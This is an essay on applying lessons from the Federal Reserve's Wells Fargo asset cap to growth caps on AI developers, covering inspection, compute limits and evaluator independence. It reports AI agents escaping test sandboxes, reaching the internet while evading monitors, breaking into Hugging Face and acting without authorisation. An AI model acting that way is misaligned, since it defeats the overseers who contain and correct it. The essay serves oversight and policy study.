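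It also changed who paid for delay. When the OCC extended the deadline for a complaint system by 33 months, the bank lost nothing by it. Under the cap, every extra quarter meant lost business. InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* puts the missed profits at about $39 billion "by one measure". Spread evenly over the seven years and four months that the cap lasted, this is about $15 million a day, so two weeks under the cap cost more than the whole $185 million settlement of 2016. (The true cost was probably lower at first and higher later, as rivals pulled ahead.)

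Before the Wells Fargo asset cap, regulators had limited growth mainly at banks that were short of capital. In American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*, the consultant Karen Petrou says it was new to impose a cap because of consumer abuses and weak controls. David Zaring, a law professor at the Wharton School, objects in the same article that good risk management is a matter of opinion, so a regulator could use this justification against any bank at any time. His objection is stronger for AI, where inspectors have even fewer agreed standards, and it is a good reason to write the conditions for a cap in advance.

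### Seven years under the cap

From the end of 2017 to early 2025, the assets of every other large US bank grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%, while Wells Fargo's barely changed, according to a Risk Quantum analysis, *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. Wells Fargo dropped from third to fourth place among US banks, and its market value fell from nearly $300 billion at the end of 2017 to $157 billion five years later, though the asset cap was only one of its problems in those years.

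New violations kept coming to light:

- In September 2021 regulators fined the bank $250 million over continuing problems in its mortgage business.
- In December 2022 it agreed to pay $3.7 billion to settle the CFPB's charges over car loans, mortgages and bank accounts.
- In September 2024 the OCC (2024) announced a formal agreement with the bank over weak controls against money laundering.

These cases show that a cap on size doesn't stop a bank from breaking the law at its existing size. They are weaker evidence that the bank was getting worse, because a violation found under the cap may have begun earlier, and a closely watched bank gets caught more often.

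The Federal Reserve (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that its governors had voted unanimously to lift the cap. By the end of 2025 the bank's assets were 11% larger than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Grew Assets by 11% After Fed Lifted Asset Cap*. The order's other provisions stayed in force until the second outside review was complete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) then ended the whole order on 5 March 2026.

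### Did the cap work?

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had been in charge of bank supervision, called the result of the asset cap "successful remediation" and credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision (*Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, 2025). Todd Baker, a banking scholar at Columbia University, told Banking Dive that the restrictions had probably made Wells Fargo a better and more efficient bank. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive since 2019, said he spent more than half his time on the risk controls that regulators wanted. A matter requiring attention (MRA) seems unlikely to have taken up that much of his time.

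But the cap was one of many pressures on the bank, which also had a new chief executive and more than a dozen other orders to satisfy, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the cap caused. Barr is also judging the work of an agency he helped to run.

The most obvious criticism of the asset cap is that the bank took so long to meet the Fed's conditions. On the night of the announcement, Tim Sloan, then the chief executive, said the bank might satisfy the Fed by the end of September 2018. According to Reuters' *Wells Fargo’s long road to lifting $1.95 trillion asset cap* (2025), citing Bloomberg, the Fed did not privately accept the bank's plans until February 2021, and the bank submitted an outside review in September 2024. If this was the first review the order required, it arrived six years late.

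Some of the delay was the bank's fault, but a cap also gives the regulator little reason to hurry. Todd Phillips, a former lawyer at another bank regulator, told American Banker that leaving the cap in place was not difficult for the Fed because it used no federal resources. The details of the bank's remaining work were confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the bank or the Fed was causing the delay.

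The cap also hurt some customers. To stay below it, the bank turned away large corporate deposits and gave priority to households. *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025) reports that Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who studied the effect, estimated that Wells Fargo lost 2.2% of all US bank deposits because of the cap. Many of those deposits went to regional banks. When the pandemic began, the Fed had to stop counting the bank's emergency loans to small businesses toward the cap so that the limit would not delay government aid.

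Chris Kotowski, an analyst at Oppenheimer, called the cap "absurd" because it counted all assets equally. A bank that has to shrink will shed its lowest-earning assets, which are usually its safest. The first year's figures partly support him. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*, another Risk Quantum analysis, reports that the bank's risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of its total assets during 2018. However, the risk-weighted assets themselves fell slightly, so the bank became riskier per dollar by holding fewer safe assets, not by taking on more risk.

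Other critics thought the Fed had lifted the cap too soon. In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters asked the Fed to reverse its decision. They counted three violations in the previous nine months, although one was only an allegation in a CFPB lawsuit. They also cited a survey by the Committee for Better Banks, in which 84% of branch workers said they were worried about pressure from sales goals. A trade union founded that group, and worried workers are more likely to join it or answer its questions. The 84% figure is therefore probably too high for the bank as a whole, but the survey is still the kind of report that examiners ignored in 2010.

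The best objection to lifting the growth restriction was that the Federal Reserve published too little evidence. Its two-page *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* mentions "numerous supervisory activities" but gives no results from them. The Fed could have published how many recently opened accounts its examiners had sampled and how many of those customers had requested. Without figures like these, outsiders have to take the Fed's word that the bank has changed.

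The OCC improved on the design in October 2024, when it capped TD Bank's American retail business at about $434 billion over failures to prevent money laundering. If the bank misses its deadlines, the OCC may make it shrink by up to 7%, or about $30 billion (OCC, 2024). Wells Fargo's limit stayed the same however late its repairs were.

### The developers' own pauses in 2026

AI developers stopped some of their own work at least four times in 2026.

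| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks, but longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
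| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the two reasons for the summer pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* reports that the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August. Meanwhile, most of the freed computing power went to OpenAI's other models.

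The September pause was shorter but broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and restarted training on 1 October.

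OpenAI clearly used the 11 days for real testing. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether harder routes exist. OpenAI itself judged that the repairs were good enough, and it announced the restart three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred. That restriction is more reassuring than the list of fixes, because an outsider could check it fairly easily.

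Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version in February dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The company had also said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In the summer, six months after the policy change, it halted part of its training after its models acted without authorisation on the internet. OpenAI had done the same a few weeks earlier, and Nolan (2026) compares the two pauses in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

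Anthropic went further in November by delaying pretraining for six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said the reasons were better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

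Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic used the delay to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems, and Amodei said the delay would continue past January if he was not satisfied.

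This is the most impressive of the four pauses because no incident forced it, though it partly served the company's own interests. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, and its filing for investors attributed a delay of more than a month to protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*. Investors would probably have wanted that protection anyway, so a delay they disliked would better test the company's willingness to pause.

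Anthropic has therefore done more than it now promises, pausing twice in the year it dropped its commitment to pause. But the February change shows that a developer can withdraw a voluntary commitment whenever keeping it looks burdensome, which is when outsiders most need the developer to keep it.

### What an outside cap would add

A cap lets a developer continue its work at the existing size for as long as the repairs take, whereas a pause stops the activity completely, which a developer can't afford for long. Wells Fargo couldn't have stopped lending for seven weeks, but it remained profitable during its seven years under a cap.

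The more important difference is who decides that the problem is solved. If Sloan had been free to make that decision, the cap might have ended after about eight months, before the bank's mortgage problems, the $3.7 billion settlement and the money-laundering failures. Sloan may have been sincere in 2018, but managers who want to grow are bad judges of whether they are ready to.

Developers can stop much faster than regulators can act. OpenAI halted its training on the day of the September incident or soon after, whereas the Fed acted 17 months after the Wells Fargo settlement. The two could therefore share the job of limiting growth. A developer should be free to stop any activity at any time, but after a serious incident it should need an outsider's agreement before it resumes growing.

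### What to limit

The Fed had an obvious measure in total assets. An AI developer has no single equivalent, and each candidate has faults.

| Limit on | Ease of checking | Link to risk | Ways round it | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Fairly easy, from records of chips and electricity | Moderate; bigger runs tend to produce more capable models | More efficient training, or using a partner's computers | Slows safety research that needs large models |
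| Number of agents with tool access, such as running code | Harder; needs complete logs | Strong; agents of this kind broke into Hugging Face | Fewer agents that run for longer | Slows testing as well as ordinary research |
| Internal use of the newest model | Moderate, from access records | Strong; problems can appear long before release | Calling a new model an update of an old one | Staff can't use the best model to look for flaws |
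| New releases | Very easy, because they are public | Weak for incidents inside the company | Updating a released model under its old name | Customers wait, while the developer may go on using the model itself |
| Number of customers | Fairly easy, from sales records | Weak | Selling through other companies | Hurts customers who did nothing wrong |

The easiest limits to check are mostly the least important. A cap on customers would cost the developer money, as the asset cap did Wells Fargo, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came out of an internal test.

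The best choice is probably to combine two limits on what happens inside the company. The developer would not let any model more capable than its current ones run agents with tool access, and it would not use more computing power on such agents than it did before the cap. Customers could keep using the models already on sale.

Computing power is a better measure to cap than the number of agents. If a developer usually runs 40,000 agents a day for two hours each, a cap on the number of agents would still let it run each one for ten hours, raising its daily total from 80,000 agent-hours to 400,000. A cap on computing power would prevent most of that growth. The developer could still get more work out of each chip by making its software more efficient, but many such gains come with new models, and the first limit would hold those back.

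Inspectors should set a daily or weekly ceiling on computing power rather than copy the Fed's averaging over two quarters, because agents can do serious damage in a weekend, while a bank's assets change slowly. If the ceiling were an average of 100 units a week over a 13-week quarter, or 1,300 in total, a developer that used 50 a week for 12 weeks could use 700 in the last one. An inspector could check a daily or weekly ceiling by comparing the agents' logs with the total use of the developer's computers. A run missing from the logs would show up as unexplained computing power.

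Kotowski's objection also applies to AI developers. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power may cut safety tests first, because they bring in no revenue. Exempting all safety work would fix that, but the developer could then relabel other projects as safety work. The Fed's 2020 exemption is a better model. Dodd Frank Update quotes the Fed's explanation that it exempted only loans from two named government programmes, and only while the programmes ran. An evaluator could likewise approve specific safety experiments one at a time and count their computing power separately.

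### When it would start and end

Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC when it capped TD Bank, had given a simple rule in a 2023 speech, which American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* quotes. The agency would consider limiting growth when a bank knew of a weakness and did not fix it on time, or when "new things break". For an AI developer, any of these events could start a cap:

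- A finding that the inspector has rated serious is still open after its deadline and one extension.
- A loss-of-control incident has the same root cause as an earlier one that the developer had reported as fixed.
- The developer has misled its inspectors or withheld records it had agreed to provide.

A high number of incidents is deliberately left off this list because including it would punish developers for good monitoring. The second event is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July, and a model did so again in September after two months of repairs. Whether both had the same root cause depends on how broadly the cause is described, so the evaluators should decide this and publish their reasons.

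Applying any of these tests at Wells Fargo would also have required judgment. By January 2013 the OCC had extended the deadline on the complaint finding three times. That would have met the first condition five years before the Fed acted if examiners had rated the finding as serious, but they did not.

Nobody in the United States can currently impose such a cap as the Fed did. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but that hardly affects agents running inside an American company. California has asked a court to order changes at OpenAI, and if the state wins, a judge could in principle set such limits. Until then, the practical route is a contract. A developer could agree with its evaluators and its board's safety committee that the cap starts when the evaluators report one of the listed events and ends only when they confirm the repairs. To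 make this more than another pledge, the developer could deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if it breaks the agreement.

The Fed lifted its cap all at once and left the rest of the order in force, but a cap on an AI developer should end in stages. The evaluators would first repeat the attacks that had worked and try variations on them, then plant known faults in the records to see whether the developer's monitors found them. If both tests went well, the developer could run more agents, perhaps a quarter more each month, and later introduce its newer model. The remaining conditions would stay in force until the controls had worked for three months at the higher level, because monitoring that works for 40,000 agents may fail with 100,000.

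Two further rules would address the complaints about the Fed. When a developer claims to have met the conditions, evaluators should have to reply within, say, 30 days and list any that remain unmet. When the cap ends, they should publish the test results, except details that would help an attacker.

### Would rivals simply overtake?

Wells Fargo's rivals gained while its growth was capped, and a capped AI developer's rivals would gain too. If the capped developer is one of the more careful ones, the limit could give the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic evidently took this risk seriously when it made its own promise to pause depend on how far ahead it was.

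A growth cap works because the developer loses by it. A limit that did the developer no harm would give it no reason to hurry, and a developer can avoid the loss by fixing supervisory findings on time. The same conditions should apply to every large developer, so that a rival that took the lead by neglecting its own controls would face a cap too. This is the strongest argument for putting caps into law, since a contract binds only those who sign it, and the least careful developer is the least likely to sign.

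The length of a cap also matters. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which implies that a seven-year cap would ruin a leading developer, while a three-month cap would hurt it but leave it able to compete. Quick decisions by the evaluators therefore matter more than they did at Wells Fargo, where the Fed could take years without putting the bank out of business.

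The reply is weakest for developers in other countries. An American cap would not bind a Chinese company, and Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He has a commercial interest in how people see the race, but if he is roughly right, a cap lasting a quarter or two would use up much of that lead. A government might reasonably accept this after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but it would not be worth it for an overdue report.

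## Where the comparison with banks fails

The Fed's growth cap and other lessons from Wells Fargo would need several changes before they suited AI developers. AI developers differ from banks in the harm they could do, in who or what misbehaves, and in how well inspectors understand what they inspect.

### Harm that nobody can refund

The OCC's 2016 order made Wells Fargo repay the customers it had harmed. Refunds could not undo the credit enquiries the bank had made without customers' consent, but they repaired most of the damage. The OCC's delay therefore mainly increased the number of people the bank had to repay.

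Refunds would not help with some of the harms people fear from AI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of someone using a model to build a biological weapon. People already blame AI for deaths, and Reuters reports that OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, warn that courts may take from a few years to more than a decade to settle AI liability cases, which could be too late for the most severe harms.

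This weakens the advice to count small incidents until they form a pattern. Suppose an inspector opens an inquiry after 32 incidents in a quarter, the threshold in the earlier example, and each incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster among the 32 is 1 − 0.999^32, or about 3%. If each incident has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 28%.

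Counting incidents is still worthwhile, but the threshold for an inquiry should depend on the worst that each type of incident could lead to. One agent getting out of its test environment should be enough, whereas the inspector can wait for a pattern before investigating invented figures in reports. People misjudge which types are harmless, though. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, saw no need to stop the test when they found the agents' message board. When the worst outcome is in doubt, the threshold should therefore start low.

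### Agents as witnesses

Wells Fargo's bankers knew that customers had not asked for the accounts. Investigators could ask the bankers why they opened them, compare their answers and hold them responsible. An AI agent will also answer questions about its behaviour, but an inspector can't assume that the answer describes what caused the behaviour. The advice about interviewing people in private and weighing a source's motives therefore doesn't carry over to agents, though it still applies to the staff who trained and launched them.

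The loss is smaller than it looks. People also conceal their reasons, as the bank's leaders did in 2015, and an inspector can partly make up for the loss by rerunning the agent.

A more serious difference is that many copies of one model can fail together. Suppose one test environment in a hundred has a fault that makes every agent in it misbehave. An inspector who reads 300 runs, 30 from each of ten environments, has a 90% chance (0.99^10) of seeing nothing wrong. If the inspector reads one run from each of 300 environments, the chance is 5%. Transaction testing still works, but the inspector should spread the sample over as many environments as possible.

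### Disagreement over what counts

Measuring AI misbehaviour is harder than counting Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts, because experts disagree about what to count. An account was unauthorised if the customer had not asked for it, yet the outside firm that reviewed the accounts could still only estimate how many were unauthorised. California's complaint refers to more than 80 losses of control, of which it says OpenAI had disclosed 27. The gap may partly reflect secrecy or delay, and partly disagreement about what deserves a report. Reuters reports that OpenAI promised in September to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which is sensible but leaves open how to judge significance. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* notes that evaluators' disclosure norms vary with their roles and interests.

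An inspector can measure how much reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers separately sort the same 100 cases into serious and minor, and each calls 20 serious. They agree on 80 cases, but only ten of those are cases both called serious. If they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 68 cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieved, which here is (80 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 38%. With agreement this poor, an inspector can learn little from a small rise in serious incidents, and even less from comparing two developers.

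The advice about registers still holds, particularly about keeping the original description of each case. Inspectors can also begin with conduct that nobody defends, such as breaking into another company's servers. For other conduct, they can check whether an agent crossed the developer's own stated limits, which requires no theory of how AI systems should behave. But a developer could set loose limits, whereas Wells Fargo couldn't have made its fake accounts acceptable by rewriting its own rules.

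### Few inspectors and new methods

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) cites an estimate that the OCC employs over 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve more than 2,300. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and has since struggled to hire enough researchers.

Evaluators' methods are also less reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents, and called the situation "a mess". *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions behind AI evaluations, such as that evaluators have thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that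 testers have brought out everything the model can do. It concludes that developers could not justify many of these assumptions well at the time.

Overseeing AI developers also requires an unusually broad range of skills. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes guidelines that call for experts in fields from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, and for audits that examine incentives inside the company.

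But bank supervisors' methods are newer than they might seem. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, explain that for many years supervisors mostly examined a bank's loans and other assets once a year. Supervisors began moving towards a broader review of risk management in the early 1990s. AI evaluators may also improve with practice, though they have less time.

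Lack of skill also explains little of the OCC's failure at Wells Fargo, because reading complaints and phoning customers required no special expertise. An ordinary auditor could likewise check whether an AI developer's logs are complete or whether it met a deadline. Predicting what a new model will do is much harder, so inspectors should be more confident in their findings about past events than in their forecasts.

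### Who has been candid?

AI developers have published many of their own failures, whereas leaders of Wells Fargo's Community Bank played theirs down to the OCC. An inspector who treats every developer as a suspect may discourage such disclosure. But many of the disclosures came late, some only after outsiders had found the failures.

Wells Fargo also shared some damaging numbers with examiners, such as the hundreds of EthicsLine complaints. The problem was how managers explained the numbers and what they left out. A developer could likewise publish dozens of accurate incident reports while misjudging or misdescribing their common cause. Supervisors therefore need to test a candid firm's explanations as much as any other firm's.

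The bigger problem may be that evaluators are not fully candid. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to "let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

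Making inspection compulsory would reduce this dependence, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Even so, an inspector may prefer access that a company gives reluctantly to no access at all.

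### Borders and state secrets

The OCC could deal with Wells Fargo's branches without an agreement with any other country. An AI developer competes with companies that an American or European regulator can't inspect. This competition weakens the case for limiting growth much more than the case for keeping a register or testing samples of runs, because these need not slow a developer down much.

The comparison is weaker still where national security is involved. A government may want to use a model that can find unknown flaws in software, and it could restrict who inspects the model or what inspectors publish. Bank examinations are confidential too, but Wells Fargo's examiners didn't need security clearances to read complaints about unwanted debit cards. AI inspectors could report to officials with clearance instead, but the public would then lose its main way of checking the inspectors.

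Bank supervisors have worked on common standards through the Basel Committee since 1974 but did not agree on minimum capital for international banks until 1988. AI evaluators are at an earlier stage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. Nearly 30 countries have backed a statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to make the largest developers follow such guidelines. O'Shaughnessy doubts that an international framework will get far before the United States has its own. The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress, would write testing requirements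 into federal law.

### Judging a failure afterwards

People study Wells Fargo because its supervisors failed. Those reviewing the files in 2016 and 2017 already knew about the fake accounts, so they knew which papers to look for, whereas examiners in 2010 did not. According to Treasury OIG's audit, in the following years the OCC also gave the bank formal findings on its use of financial models, its management of regulatory risk, and its lack of an effective programme against unfair or deceptive practices. If the bank had collapsed because of a faulty model, reviewers would probably have written about ignored warnings on models.

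Inspectors at other firms may also have seen similar signals where little was wrong. Correia and colleagues found that over 80% of the American banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had first received a public enforcement action, but so had 35% of those that survived. About 3.4% of the banks in the main sample failed during the financial crisis. If all these rates applied to one group of banks, only about 7% of those with an enforcement action would have failed, and an enforcement action is a much stronger warning than a newspaper article.

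There is no figure for how many honest banks had similar staff complaints about sales, because both reviews of the OCC's conduct cover only Wells Fargo. Suppose one of 40 large banks had a widespread fake-account problem, and a quarter of the others also had hundreds of complaints and a critical newspaper story. An examiner who accused every bank with those signs would accuse about eleven banks, about ten of them wrongly.

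But phoning 140 customers at each of the eleven banks would take only 1,540 calls. Hindsight therefore weakens the claim that the examiners should have known about the fake accounts much more than it weakens the claim that they should have checked. The examiners themselves had also linked the complaints to the sales goals in 2010, so reviewers in 2017 were not the first to make the connection.

Successful supervision is even harder to study, since a scandal that an examiner prevents leaves little trace. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* shows that supervisors can be judged only to a limited extent by what happens afterwards. We can learn how inspection goes wrong from one failure at the OCC, but not how often it does.

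### Does closer supervision work?

The best evidence that supervision matters comes from the move of a supervisory office. In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the office responsible for Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, for reasons unrelated to the lenders' condition. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, leaving two field agents to cover almost 500 lenders.

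The rules did not change, so *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) could isolate the effect of losing the supervisors. It compares federally chartered lenders in the region with similar lenders elsewhere. By the end of 1985, the share of assets in riskier property investments had risen by about 7 percentage points more among the affected lenders. The increase stopped when outside examiners arrived in early 1986. A local property boom is an unlikely explanation, because comparable commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not show this pattern. The affected lenders were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more.

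Other researchers have used different comparisons. Hirtle and colleagues looked at the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016). Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela used old telephone directories to find out when OCC field offices had closed, as they describe in *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, also examines closures. Correia and colleagues used banks that federal and state agencies took turns examining. Some of these banks happened to get the stricter federal examiners early in the 2008 crisis.

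| Study | Change in supervision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hirtle and colleagues | More hours | Ratios of bad loans 15% to 25% lower; growth and profitability not lower |
| CLS Blue Sky Blog | Local OCC office closed | Capital ratio 3.7% lower than at nearby banks (for example, 7.7% of assets instead of 8%); dividends 10% higher; more failures two to three years later |
| Lim and colleagues | Local office closed | More lending and risk-taking; larger loan losses and more failures in 2008–09 |
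| Correia and colleagues | Stricter examiners | Chance of failure 3.2 percentage points higher, with weak banks closed about a year sooner and at lower cost; less lending |

The higher failure rate in the last row partly reflects effective supervision, because stricter examiners closed weak banks that others would have left open. Each method has limitations. For example, Hirtle and colleagues could not rule out that the banks getting extra hours of supervision faced less competition. But the studies use different methods and mostly agree that closer supervision reduces financial risk.

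*Supervisory oversight and internal fraud in failing banks* (Chernykh, 2017) examines misconduct at 207 Russian banks that failed between 2014 and 2017. On average, 53.5% of the assets on their books were false. Banks with a permanent resident examiner had significantly less fraud. Extra inspections were associated with less fraud where corruption was low, but more where it was high. The paper is an unfinished draft and covers only failed banks. It can't establish whether the examiners prevented fraud or the regulator sent them to banks with less of it.

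This research most strongly supports using inspectors at AI developers when a company knowingly takes a risk that shows up in its records. It gives much less reason to expect them to uncover hidden misconduct, and the OCC's resident team at Wells Fargo is a counterexample. Unlike embedded evaluators, bank supervisors can also order corrections, and the studies don't separate the effect of that power from the effect of watching the bank.

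### The case for inspecting AI developers more closely

Some of these differences are reasons to inspect AI developers more closely than banks. If a disaster can't be remedied, inspectors need to catch problems earlier. If standards are poor and failures are hard to predict, inspectors can't rely on a few trusted ratios and have to look at more of the raw evidence.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the reward signals used in training and how the developer responded to warning signs, as well as the finished model. At Wells Fargo, this would have been like having an examiner present when managers set the sales goals and when the first complaints arrived.

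Current inspection of AI developers is far less intense than bank supervision. Apollo's team at OpenAI has 24 person-months, whereas a resident team of 60, about the size of the OCC's at Wells Fargo, puts in 720 a year, or 30 times as much. The gap in real coverage is smaller, because the bank had far more staff and branches to cover and OpenAI has other assessors. Even so, it is hard to justify giving a company whose agents broke into Hugging Face only a fraction of the attention that a bank gets.

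The main objection is that the OCC had plenty of attention but directed it elsewhere. More evaluators with unreliable methods could also produce more reports that nobody knows how to interpret, and each additional person with access to a developer's systems could leak information. These are good reasons to concentrate the extra work on training and on the internal use of the newest models, where a serious problem can start before any customer sees it. For pay, board oversight and products already on sale, about as much inspection as a large bank receives should be enough.
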